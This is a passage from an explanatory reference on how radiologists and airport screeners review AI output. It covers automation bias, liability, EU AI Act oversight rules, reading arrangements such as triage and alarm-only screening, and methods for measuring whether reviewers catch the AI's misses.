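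One view is that radiologists remain responsible for a miss because they chose to use the AI and could have overruled it, and delegating a task doesn't remove responsibility for the result. This view is also practical, because patients know whom to hold responsible and radiologists, who have the last chance to catch an error, have a reason to try.

The opposing view is that the radiologist did nothing wrong by deferring to the AI. If the AI is right in 80 out of 100 such disagreements, a radiologist who always trusts his own judgment will be wrong 80 times. Courts and colleagues could come to see deferring to the AI as good practice, and this patient's case as one of the 20 in which the AI is wrong.

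Lang and colleagues think neither view is enough. They argue that responsibility normally requires knowledge and control, and that an AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect leaves gaps in responsibility that no single person fills. They propose that doctors, hospitals, programmers and companies each voluntarily accept some responsibility, even for harm that isn't strictly their fault. That might give a grieving family more people to talk to, but a company facing a large damages claim has a strong reason to refuse.

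The radiologist in this case saw the tumour and weighed the AI's opinion against his own, whereas the one in this reference's opening example never noticed it. Deferring reasonably to the AI is easier to defend than failing to look, but a court may be unable to tell from the signed report which one happened.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Companies must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on it, which the article calls automation bias.

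Article 14's requirements are sensible, and they put part of the duty on the maker. But if Doctorow's summary of the research is right, automation bias persists in people who know about it, so awareness is a weak remedy. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of AI misses that overseers must catch, or specify who is liable when they fail.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a similar criticism of American rules for government AI, arguing that a person can be formally responsible while deferring to the machine in practice. He reports that people in his own research relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. He wants agencies to test whether reviewers can still detect failures after using a system repeatedly.

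Hospitals won't have to meet these rules soon. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Act applies to airport security equipment only indirectly, because officials must take its requirements into account when they write the rules for approving that equipment.

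### Who answers at the checkpoint

Jeh Johnson, then the Homeland Security secretary, reassigned the TSA's acting administrator, Melvin Carraway, the same day ABC News published the leaked results of the 2015 tests. Johnson also ordered more training for officers and new tests of the screening equipment. Carraway had real power over the agency's procedures, but he had run it for only about five months and can hardly have created most of the weaknesses that the auditors found.

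An officer who fails a covert test faces remedial training, which is mild compared with a malpractice suit and is meant to improve performance. Passengers usually can't sue the officer personally, because a 1988 law makes the federal government the defendant when its employees are accused of negligence at work.

Officers are also unlikely to find out about their real misses, because a forgotten gun that gets through a checkpoint usually goes home with its owner. A missed tumour keeps growing, and the old X-ray shows where it was, so a radiologist can be blamed years later for a single image. An officer may miss many real guns and hear only about the fake ones used in tests.

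Doctorow's version of the accountability sink, a person placed to take the blame, fits radiology better than airports. Half of the mock jurors blamed a radiologist for a bleed that the AI had missed too, and the Alabama licence shows how a company can leave the doctor liable. How unfair this is depends on the working conditions. A radiologist with only 29 seconds for each image is close to being what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Airport officers have even less control over what a body scanner's software misses, but nobody seems to have singled them out for public blame in 2015.

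The checkpoint is a better example of Davies's point. Carraway's removal showed the public that someone had answered for the failure, but GAO later found that the TSA was slow to fix the weaknesses its own inspectors had reported.

In medicine, an injured patient can at least sue the hospital or doctor, and losing a case might persuade a hospital to change its AI's settings or give radiologists more time. If the only result is a payment from the radiologist's insurer, radiologists will keep reading scans the same way.

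## How should cases be divided between the AI and the reviewer?

To help its radiologists catch more of what the AI misses, a hospital can change who looks at which scans and when they see the AI's result. There are five main arrangements, and airports use versions of some of them. To compare them, take 10,000 screening mammograms that include 60 cancers, of which the AI marks 51 and misses nine.

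### Seeing the marks from the start

In concurrent reading, the radiologist has the AI's marks available from the start. One radiologist looks at all nine cancers the AI missed and could catch any of them, but the readers in Taib's study found far fewer of the AI's misses when they used AI than when they read without it.

AI is attractive because it could speed up reading, but the time saved is uncertain. Hall (2025), in *AI Facilitates Greater Accuracy and Longer Fixation Time on Suspicious Areas*, reports that radiologists in the Dutch eye-tracking study took 30.8 seconds per exam with AI and 29.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The Swedish radiologists in Al-Bazzaz's study read much faster with AI but found fewer cancers. Radiologists who speed up have to leave something out, and the easiest thing to skip is a careful search of an image the AI hasn't marked.

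The Dutch radiologists had to click a button to see the AI's marks. Gommers and colleagues suggest that the radiologists searched as usual until they clicked, which would explain why they took about as long to first look at the tumour with AI as without it. If so, a hospital could protect part of the search from the marks' influence by hiding them at first. But the radiologists could see the AI's overall rating of the exam before clicking, and a low rating may be as reassuring as an image with no marks.

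### Reading first

In independent first reading, the radiologist sees the AI's output only after recording a judgment. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, British readers used older detection software this way and could add findings after opening the prompts.

If radiologists read first, all nine missed cancers get an ordinary reading, but the final decision may be no safer. In the Milan experiment, radiologists who read first still switched from correct judgments to the AI's wrong ones about a third of the time.

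The Scottish trial in Grampian avoided this problem because the AI could prompt another look at a woman the readers had cleared but couldn't cancel a recall. Under that rule, a radiologist who has spotted one of the nine missed cancers gets no chance to change their mind. But the AI also can't remove the readers' false alarms.

Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result can add little time, though the usual objection is that it saves none, which rules it out for a hospital that can't keep up with its scans. At 30 seconds each, the 1,345 cases given a second look in Grampian would take about 11 hours, or about an hour for each of the 11 extra cancers found. Reading first may also help the radiologist in court, since mock jurors were more lenient when the radiologist had looked at the scan both without and with the AI.

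### The AI as a second reader

Programmes that use double reading can have the AI do one of the two readings. A person and the AI read each exam separately, and if either flags it, radiologists discuss whether to call the woman back. This halves the initial reading that people do. Only one person instead of two looks for the nine missed cancers, but that person hasn't seen the AI's result.

A second human reader can find many cancers that the first misses. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 screening exams, the first radiologist found 616 cancers and the second found another 82. The second reader also had 612 more women called back, or about seven for each extra cancer. An AI that replaces the second reader has to make up for the extra cancers that reader would have found.

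In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of about 55,000 women so that researchers could compare how many cancers different combinations of readers found. The AI alone found 246 cancers, and all three readers together found 269, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2023).

| Who read the mammograms | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
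| AI alone | 246 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

In the trial, the two radiologists found 23 cancers that the AI had missed. One radiologist caught 15 of them, and the other eight were caught only by the second. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI therefore meant missing those eight cancers but finding 19 that both radiologists had missed. The trial's count leaves out cancers that the AI and both radiologists missed, so the radiologists caught a smaller share of the AI's misses than the figure of 23 might suggest.

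The AI also made more work for the people who settle disagreements. One radiologist and the AI flagged 21 percent more exams than two radiologists did. But after discussing the flagged exams, the radiologists called 4 percent fewer women back for further tests.

The discussion is also a point at which the programme can lose a cancer that somebody has already spotted. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the share of flagged women whom the radiologists called back:

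| Who flagged the exam | Women called back |
|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 57.2% |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 82.6% |

A cancer that the AI misses and only one radiologist spots belongs in the second row, where six out of seven exams were dismissed after discussion. Most of those women were presumably healthy, but *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two studies in which interval cancers were more common after such a dismissal than after both readers had cleared the exam. A radiologist's flag was much more likely to lead to a recall when the AI agreed. Some of that may be deference to the AI, though exams that both flag probably do look worse.

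The radiologists may also have dismissed too many of the exams that only the AI had flagged. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found that women called back after an AI flag were more likely to have cancer than those called back after a radiologist's flag. But some of this difference is to be expected, because the radiologists called back only one in 22 of the women flagged by the AI alone and would tend to choose the most suspicious cases.

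Later results have mostly been good. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reports that when AI fully replaced one radiologist in routine screening, radiologists found more cancers and called back fewer women, though they had more exams to discuss. In a Dutch study led by Ritse Mann, one reader with AI also found more cancers than two readers, according to AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*. But in the London study, arbitration removed almost all of the AI's advantage.

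Even older detection software could sometimes replace a second reader. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, describes a British trial in which one reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers without it found 7.06. The reader with CAD called back more women (3.9 percent against 3.4). All the readers were experienced, so a less experienced radiologist might not have done as well.

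### Sorting by score

In triage, the AI scores each exam before anyone looks at it, and the score determines how many people read it. MASAI gave most exams one reader and the highest-scoring ones two. Under this arrangement, at least one person looks for each of the nine missed cancers, though that person may know that the score was low.

A bolder version leaves the lowest-scoring exams to the AI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that tested this on 30,724 past exams. Sending only high-risk exams to radiologists would have cut human reading by about 70 percent and missed 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening had found. Two people normally read each exam in Norway, so a cut that large would leave at least 40 percent of exams with no human reader.

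Among 60 women with cancer, 2.7 percent is one or two whose cancer a radiologist would have found. That may be acceptable if the programme uses the saved time to find more cancers elsewhere. But the study used old exams, so it couldn't measure how carefully radiologists would read the exams still assigned to them.

Radiologists might read the exams that remain after AI triage more carefully, because cancer is more common among them. Jeremy Wolfe doubts that the increase is large enough to make much difference. In an editorial that Hall quotes, he supposes that 0.4 percent of the women in a North American screening programme have cancer. If the AI removes half the exams and no cancers, the rate among the rest only doubles, to 0.8 percent, and radiologists still see more than a hundred healthy women for each one with cancer. To reach 5 percent, the AI would have to remove 92 percent of exams.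 Any gain in vigilance from ordinary triage is probably small, so the better reason to use it is that it saves time.

### Looking only at alarms

For hold baggage, airports already use alarm-only screening, in which officers see only the images that raise an alarm. Smiths Detection's *Next major advance in checkpoint security* says that European standards from 2015 onwards certify scanners for it. Cabin bags are harder to screen this way because passengers can reach them during the flight, so the software has to find guns and knives as well as explosives.

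Since April 2023, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) has allowed airports to use approved software instead of a screener to check some images of cabin bags. The scanner must detect explosives automatically, and the software checks for other banned items. A screener must still view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine.

In January, SeeTrue (2026) said its certification by the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) allows "Image on Alarm Only" screening and that some airports, which it didn't name, were already using it. After its certification in April, Smiths Detection said officers could now skip routine image review. By late July, ECAC's list still had only these two developers, both certified to Standard 1, the lowest of three.

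Some airports have installed the software without clearly adopting alarm-only screening. Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* describes Smiths's system, used on more than 50 scanners at Frankfurt Airport, as an aid to staff who analyse images, and says staff decide what to do about the items it detects. In July, SeeTrue (2026) announced that the TSA had certified its software for one model of scanner. The software had been installed in some TSA PreCheck lanes at Indianapolis and at airports serving World Cup host cities, where it shows its results on the officer's screen. The announcement doesn't mention alarm-only screening. Canada's CATSA is testing an alarm-only mode at its own facility and wants to try it at an airport.

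If an airport adopts alarm-only screening, in which reviewers see only the bags the AI flags, nobody checks the bags it clears, so a bag with a knife that the software doesn't recognise goes back to its owner.

Random checks are a partial exception. According to Smiths Detection, the software must also raise alarms on some bags at random, and the required share falls as the standard rises, to 10 percent at Standard 3. At that rate, even officers who made no mistakes would catch only about one in ten of the AI's misses. The share is presumably higher at Standard 1, but the detailed requirements are in a Commission decision that isn't public.

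Having officers view only the images the AI flags does less harm if they weren't catching many of the AI's misses anyway. In one of Huegli's experiments, screeners found only 18 percent of the bombs that the AI had not marked inside electronic devices in packed bags. Giving up that check would lose few detections, and officers with fewer images to view might handle the alarms better. The Chinese detection model also caught a larger share of banned items than the inspectors did.

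But an average hit rate can be misleading at an airport, because a smuggler who discovers that the software misses a particular kind of knife can bring one on every trip, whereas a human screener might notice it on any of them. Smiths says that developers can't change a certified algorithm without recertifying it, so a known weakness could last for some time. Smiths also says that algorithms "do not need breaks, get tired or make mistakes", but the Chinese model did make mistakes, clearing 339 bags in which inspectors had found banned items.

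### When officers can't dismiss an alarm

Screeners also dismiss many correct alarms. An airport can prevent this by physically searching every bag that sets off an alarm, whatever the screener thinks of the image.

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared three arrangements with screeners from two international airports: no detector, a detector whose alarms the screener could dismiss, and a detector whose decision was final. Detection was best when the detector's decision was final. False alarms rose slightly, to a level that Hättenschwiler and colleagues thought an airport could accept.

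The detector helped experienced screeners only with bare explosives, because they were already good at spotting complete bombs. Screeners with less than a year in the job got better at finding both. This suggests that automating the decision makes most sense when people can't judge the object by looking at it.

European rules now do roughly that. When a scanner raises an explosives alarm, the airport has to screen the bag again by another method, unless the scanner was installed before July 2023 and is used without the new software. When the software marks a gun or knife, the screener can look at the image and dismiss the alarm. A person can usually tell whether something is a knife but can't see what a block of organic material is made of.

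Mandatory searches don't help with bombs that the detector misses, because those bombs don't trigger a search. The equivalent in medicine, calling back every woman the AI flags, would also be a much greater burden than searching a bag. If every woman whose AI flag the London arbitrators dismissed had been called back, about 25 women would have had unnecessary tests for each cancer found, even if the tests had found every cancer.

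### How many alarms to raise

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold reduces AI misses but increases false alarms. CASRA (2021) says designers usually put reducing misses first. That makes sense in alarm-only screening, where a miss is nearly always final, but it can backfire when a person is free to ignore the alarms.

In the earlier invented example, the AI caught 85 percent of cancers, and the reader reported 92 percent of those it caught and 25 percent of those it missed, so together they found 82 percent. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold so that the AI catches 90 percent. If the extra false alarms make the reader more dismissive, so that they report only 85 percent of the marked cancers, the pair will find:

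0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 79%

The more sensitive AI has made the AI and reader together perform worse. With these figures, the change helps only if the reader still reports more than about 88 percent of the marked cancers.

Training might help readers cope with more prompts. The British readers in the study of CAD prompts spent two months learning to use the software. In their first practice sets, 25 percent of cases were cancers, and the researchers gradually lowered this to 5 percent so that readers would get used to dismissing false prompts. This training could also get readers used to dismissing correct prompts.

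### Showing how sure the AI is

A display can also show the reviewer how much to trust each result. At the Radiological Society of North America's meeting, which ended on December 3, 2026, researchers presented a system that sorts AI results on mammograms into reliable positive, reliable negative and uncertain zones. For uncertain results, the display includes advice that radiologists rely on their own judgment.

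Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that average sensitivity was 95 percent with this display (93 percent in the article's summary), 73.3 percent with a standard AI and 61.7 percent without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly.

That would be a large improvement, but the test was very unlike screening. Readers without AI were wrong about a third of the time when they cleared an exam, so cancer must have been very common in the test set. In real screening, almost every exam that a radiologist clears is cancer-free. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist who worked on the system, says it needs to be tested in larger studies with more readers and more varied patients.

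How much the display helps with exams the AI misses depends on which zone they fall into. If most are in the uncertain zone, the display prompts radiologists to judge those exams for themselves. But if the AI is confidently wrong, the display labels the exam a reliable negative, and a radiologist may trust that label more than an ordinary low score.

The AI's uncertainty can also determine who reads an exam. Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands studied "hybrid reading", in which the AI decides alone when it is certain and radiologists read the rest. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI's AUC was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it wasn't, so its stated confidence is a useful guide to its accuracy. Hybrid reading found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women, the same as two radiologists, with about the same number of recalls.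 Even with an AUC of 0.96, the AI can still be wrong when it is certain, and no radiologist would see those exams.

### When a check isn't worth its cost

In some cases it may be better to have no human check. Imagine software that measures narrowing of the spinal canal on MRI scans as accurately as a specialist. A mistake rarely does much harm, because a surgeon will examine the patient and look at the scan before operating. In a country with few radiologists, patients might wait months for someone to read their scan, or nobody might ever read it. Requiring a radiologist to check the software's measurements would then harm patients by delaying or preventing their diagnosis.

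The argument is weaker for cancer screening, where a miss can be fatal, but checking takes a lot of time there too. In the German study, radiologists using the AI viewer found 20 cancers in exams tagged as normal. Reading all the normal-tagged exams twice, at 16 seconds a reading, took nearly 1,400 hours, or about 70 hours per cancer, and the radiologists recalled about 95 women for each cancer found. The second looks in Grampian took about an hour per cancer and led to five recalls for each. A programme short of radiologists might therefore find more cancers by leaving the normal-tagged exams to the AI and spending the time on second looks at suspicious ones.

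One reply is that 70 hours isn't much time to spend to catch a cancer. At the $300,000 a year that Doctorow assumes for a radiologist, those hours cost about $10,000 in pay, though follow-up tests would add to that. If the normal tag was making the German radiologists less careful, hiding it would also help them catch more cancers in the same hours of reading.

An AI's miss rate can also change. A software update or a new scanner could make the AI miss three times as many cancers, and a programme in which nobody reads the normal-tagged exams might not find out until the interval cancers appeared. This is a good reason for people to keep reading some of those exams, but it doesn't show that they have to read them all.

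### Which arrangement suits which conditions

The choice depends mostly on how many of the AI's misses a person would catch, and on how many people are available to look.

| Arrangement | Who can catch an AI miss | Reading time | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent reading | The reviewer, with the AI's result available | About the same, or less if reviewers search less | The AI misses very little, or tests show that reviewers still catch its misses |
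| Independent first reading | The reviewer, before seeing the AI's result | The same as without AI, plus second looks | There are enough reviewers, and they can see many of the targets the AI misses |
| AI as a separate reader | One reviewer instead of two, if arbitration doesn't overrule them | About half of double reading, plus more arbitration | Two people already read each case, and arbitrators have time for more disagreements |
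| Triage by AI score | One reviewer for low-scoring cases, or nobody in the boldest version | 44% less in MASAI, about 70% less in the Norwegian simulation | Reviewers are scarce, and the AI rarely gives a low score to a case with a target |
| Alarm-only screening | Nobody, apart from random checks | Only the time spent on alarms and random checks | The AI misses very little, and people would catch few of its misses anyway |

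## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers catch the AI's misses?

Several of these arrangements make sense only if reviewers catch a good share of the AI's misses, and most hospitals probably don't know whether theirs do. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), cites a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly check even the AI's accuracy.

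### Why the usual figures don't help

In the same example of 10,000 mammograms, the AI marks 51 of the 60 cancers and misses nine. If a radiologist who used to find six of those nine now finds none, the share of exams the radiologist judges correctly falls by only 0.06 percentage points. The radiologist's rate of agreement with the AI rises, because there are six fewer disagreements.

Hospitals can also check an AI by comparing its output with the radiologist's final report. Brady and colleagues accept the report as a stand-in for the truth, because nobody can measure an AI's sensitivity in real time. But a cancer that both miss then counts as a correct all-clear, so the AI appears more sensitive when the radiologist catches fewer of its misses. If the AI marks 51 of 60 cancers and the radiologist reports those 51 plus six of the nine it missed, the AI appears to have caught 51 of 57, or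 89 percent. If the radiologist finds none of the nine, the figure rises to 51 of 51, or 100 percent.

Brady and colleagues also write that when AI assists radiologists, its failures are "typically identified by the user" before the report is final. A hospital needs to find out whether this is true of its own radiologists.

A hospital therefore needs to know how often its reviewers catch the cases the AI misses, and how often the same reviewers catch those cases when working without the AI. Taib and colleagues had both figures (39 percent with AI and 71 percent without), but the baggage experiments did not.

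### How many AI misses it takes

Suppose reviewers find 70 percent of these cases unaided, and the hospital wants to know if the AI has lowered that to 50 percent. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall if it is real, while accepting a 5 percent risk of reporting a change when there is none. The number of AI misses needed in each condition is:

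n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. The middle bracket reflects how much each hit rate varies by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, a smaller fall takes many more misses to detect. Detecting a fall from 70 to 60 percent would take about 350 misses in each condition.

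If there are six cancers per 1,000 exams and the AI catches 85 percent of them, it misses 0.9 per 1,000 exams. An organisation would need 100,000 exams read with AI to collect 90 misses, and another 100,000 read without AI for comparison. A programme that reads 50,000 mammograms a year would need four years. Measuring a single radiologist who reads 10,000 a year would take 20 years.

Even then, the hospital would have to wait for its answer until the cancers that both the AI and the reviewer had missed were diagnosed, either between screenings or at the next one. By that time, the AI's maker may well have updated the software.

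Taib's experiment got a clear result from only 14 AI misses because ten people read each one twice. Having many people read the same cases saves a lot of time, but the hospital must already know which cases contain a cancer that the AI misses. It can't know that about current patients, so it has to use old cases with known outcomes.

### How airports test screeners

Because real weapons are rare, airports have long used threat image projection. The software blends a stored X-ray image of a threat, such as a gun, knife or bomb, into the X-ray of a passenger's bag at a random position. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied four years of results from a European airport, covering 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, mostly of bombs, and its software projected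 an image onto 2.9 percent of bags.

A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projected image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the image removed. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. The system records each projected image as a hit or a miss, and the airport calculates each screener's hit rate, often every six months. Under EU rules, a screener whose rate is too low must have more training. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

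The projected images are not always realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport and judged that about a third contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, an unlikely hiding place. Screeners found such problems in 65 percent of the images where the software had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, and in 8 percent of those where it had used a bag. A screener who learns to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding real threats.

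Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on projected threats with the results of 1,184 covert tests that used real items in bags. Screeners with higher scores were more likely to pass, with nearly 50 percent better odds for a score one standard deviation higher. But screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so a score of 90 percent doesn't mean that a screener would find 90 percent of real weapons. Average scores also rose over the four years, which may be because the screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images.

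The hit rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would get a perfect score. The airport's system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of the rejected bags contained things like oversized bottles, so Buser and colleagues couldn't work out how many were false alarms.

Projected threats may also improve detection by making targets less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted them, compared with airports that hadn't. In the paper's own experiments, students searched for rare letters, and the researchers added displays that always contained a target. In one experiment, the hit rate on the ordinary displays rose from 68 to 76 percent, with no significant change in false alarms.

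The benefit depended on what the extra displays contained. When students had to look for two letters, T and O, and the extra displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Real weapons have more in common than those letters do, so practice might carry over better at an airport. But seeding obvious cancers may not help radiologists find the subtle ones that an AI misses.

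### Seeding the AI's misses

The X-ray machines in Buser's study had no automated explosives detection, so the scores don't measure how well screeners review a detector's output. To test that, an organisation has to insert test targets that the AI leaves unmarked.

If the software projects a gun into the image before the AI analyses it, the AI will mark most of the guns, and the test will mainly show whether screeners accept correct alarms. If it projects the gun afterwards, the AI will appear to have missed even large, obvious guns that it would have caught. Screeners will find those easily and get a false idea of what the AI misses.

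A better test would be to run the AI on a library of known targets, keep the ones it misses, and show those to reviewers with the AI's real output. A hospital could use old mammograms from women whose biopsies later confirmed cancer. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. These tests would measure only the AI, but the institution could then use the cases the AI missed to test its radiologists.

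The hospital would have to rebuild its library whenever the software or its marking threshold changed. AuntMinnie describes a cancer that one AI marked at a threshold of 2.91 but not at 3.06.

To measure the AI's effect, the hospital also needs reviewers to read some of these cases without it. A single exam with no AI output would stand out, so it would be better to switch the AI off for whole reading sessions, chosen at random. Choosing at random also avoids a weakness of Taib's experiment, in which the reading with AI always came second. The hospital should also plant some healthy cases and some cancers that the AI does mark. Otherwise, a radiologist who recognised an unmarked case as planted would know that it contained a cancer.

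Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. Adding 90 unmarked cancers a year to a programme that reads 50,000 mammograms would triple the number of AI misses, from 45 to 135. The prevalence effect suggests that radiologists would then search unmarked exams a bit more carefully. That's welcome if the seeding is permanent, but if the programme planned to stop seeding, the results would overstate how well radiologists would catch the AI's misses afterwards.

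### Objections to planting fake patients

Evans and colleagues showed that a hospital can plant test cases in radiology. They slipped 100 old mammograms into a breast-screening service, gave each one a fictitious name, date of birth and patient number and a suitable medical history, and kept the readings out of the official records. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Evans and colleagues suggest using the method for routine quality checks. At their rate of 50 planted cancers in nine months, a hospital would need about 16 months to plant 90.

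The records pose legal as well as technical problems. Jeremy Wolfe said in WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* that the team's original method "would have turned out to be a felony" because it would have interfered with records that the hospital reports to the state.

Another danger is that someone acts on a planted case, for example by urgently trying to reach the doctor of a patient who doesn't exist. Evans and colleagues prevented this by telling radiologists that a case was planted as soon as they tried to file an abnormal report. This also protects real patients, because a radiologist who suspects that a cancer is planted can find out by filing the report.

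Wolfe's main objection was time. He told WBUR that radiologists were already reading as many cases as they could and wouldn't welcome having their workload doubled with fake patients. But he was discussing planting enough cancers to make them common, which could take nearly one fake patient for every real one. Measuring the hit rate takes far fewer fake patients. Reading 180 planted cancers, half with AI and half without, would take an hour and a half at 30 seconds each, though preparing them would take much longer.

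Winning radiologists' trust may be harder. The radiologists in Evans's experiment had agreed to take part, and baggage screeners know that the airport monitors them with projected images. Radiologists may be much less willing to take part if the hospital uses the results to discipline them. They would also have a reason to call back more women, since that's the easiest way to avoid missing a planted cancer.

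A radiologist's personal score would also be mostly noise. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. They write that a score with consequences for an individual should have a reliability of at least 0.8. Screeners needed an average of 125 projected images to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. Reliability rises with the number of images according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

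new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the old reliability and k is the new number of images divided by the old number. If planted cancers behaved like projected threats, a score based on ten of them would have a reliability of about 0.16. A hospital can pool the results from all its radiologists to learn whether its arrangement works, but it can't fairly single out the worst radiologist from scores based on ten cases.

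### Test sets, audits and logs

A hospital can use a test set instead of planting fake patients. Everyone who reads mammograms for the NHS's breast screening programme has to take part in PERFORMS, which gives them sets of 60 difficult exams and tells them how they did compared with other readers. According to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, experienced radiologists choose the exams and mark where each cancer is, and readers view the exams on their own clinic's system.

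The PERFORMS scheme could provide much of what is needed to test how well people review AI output. AuntMinnie reports that researchers ran Lunit's AI on exams that 552 readers had already assessed without it. At the developer's suggested threshold, the AI had a sensitivity of 84 percent, so it missed about 11 of the 70 breasts with cancer. The scheme's records should show how often unaided readers found those 11. If readers then assessed similar cancers with the AI's output on the screen, the scheme would have hit rates with and without the AI.

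The organisers could also build a set mainly from AI misses. They have already made a specialised set for a different purpose. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes an optional set that taught readers which harmless features they didn't need to call women back for. Among 317 readers who took ordinary sets before and after it, the recall rate was significantly lower afterwards, though the later set may have contained easier cases.

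Test results are somewhat related to real performance. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers and found that those with higher sensitivity on a test set improved more in the clinic (a correlation of 0.69). Readers with lower specificity also improved more, so part of the gain may have come from calling back more women.

But readers know when they are taking a test, and cancer is common in the test set, so they will probably miss fewer cancers than they do in the clinic, as Evans's radiologists did. A hospital should therefore pay more attention to the difference between the hit rates with and without AI than to either rate alone. Even that difference could be misleading if readers defer to the AI more on a busy day at work than in a test.

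Audits and logs use real patients. A log of disagreements shows which women the radiologist called back after the AI had cleared them, and follow-up tests show which of those women had cancer. An audit checks the earlier images of women diagnosed later for cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The hospital needs the log and the audit to calculate the radiologists' hit rate, which is the number of AI misses they caught divided by the number they caught or could have caught. It also has to keep the AI's output on file to identify those misses.

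Deciding which cancers a radiologist could have caught is partly a matter of opinion. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share missed range from 10 to 35 percent, depending partly on whether the reviewers know that a cancer appeared later. Mixing the images being audited with images from healthy patients would make the audit fairer.

An audit also needs a comparison without AI. A hospital that now uses AI for every exam could run it on mammograms from the years before it had the software. It could then count how many of the cancers missed by the AI its radiologists had found at the time. This takes no extra reading, but the radiologists, scanners and patients may have changed since then.

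A hospital can spot some problems quickly from the log alone. If radiologists used to call back 12 of every 1,000 women the AI cleared and now call back three, the hospital has reason to ask why. A steady rate is weak evidence that radiologists still catch the AI's misses, since German radiologists using the AI viewer found fewer cancers in exams the AI had tagged normal without calling back fewer women. Logs are more useful when radiologists record a judgment before seeing the AI's output, because the hospital can then count how often they abandon a correct finding.

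Checking a random sample of the exams that both the AI and the reviewer cleared would be nearly useless for a rare disease. About one cleared exam in 1,000 contains a cancer, so a second reader would have to check tens of thousands of exams to find a few dozen cancers.

### Practice with frequent targets

A hospital could also try to improve vigilance directly with practice sessions like the bursts of common targets that helped volunteers find rare ones. Wolfe calls this a "booster shot". He says in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that it worked in the laboratory, "at least for a while", and that he hoped to test it on radiologists. In the experiments with letters, one block of 50 practice displays raised detection about as much as scattering 50 extra targets through the session.

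It's unclear how long the benefit lasts. The new TSA officers still did better in the next set of bags, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) says the effect wears off within a few dozen images. If so, a radiologist reading 100 mammograms in a sitting would need several sessions.

Chen and Howe tried to make the benefit last by adding fake targets throughout the search. They compared this with double reading, using students and simulated images. Only one student, instead of two, read each image, which left time for enough fake targets to raise prevalence from 4 to 44 percent. In the more realistic of two experiments, the students probably found more of the real targets, but their false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20 percent. The students were no better at telling targets from harmless spots, and Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic.

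None of these experiments used AI. A practice session for reviewers of AI output should include many cancers that the AI left unmarked, so that the reviewers see what its misses look like. Their scores in the session would be a poor measure of how they work the rest of the day, because they would know that cancers are common there.

### What the results should change

Brady and colleagues recommend re-evaluating every AI at least once a year. They also say that a hospital should decide in advance whom to notify if performance drops, and how to keep working while it finds the cause. The same plan should cover the reviewers. The right response depends on both hit rates, as these invented results show:

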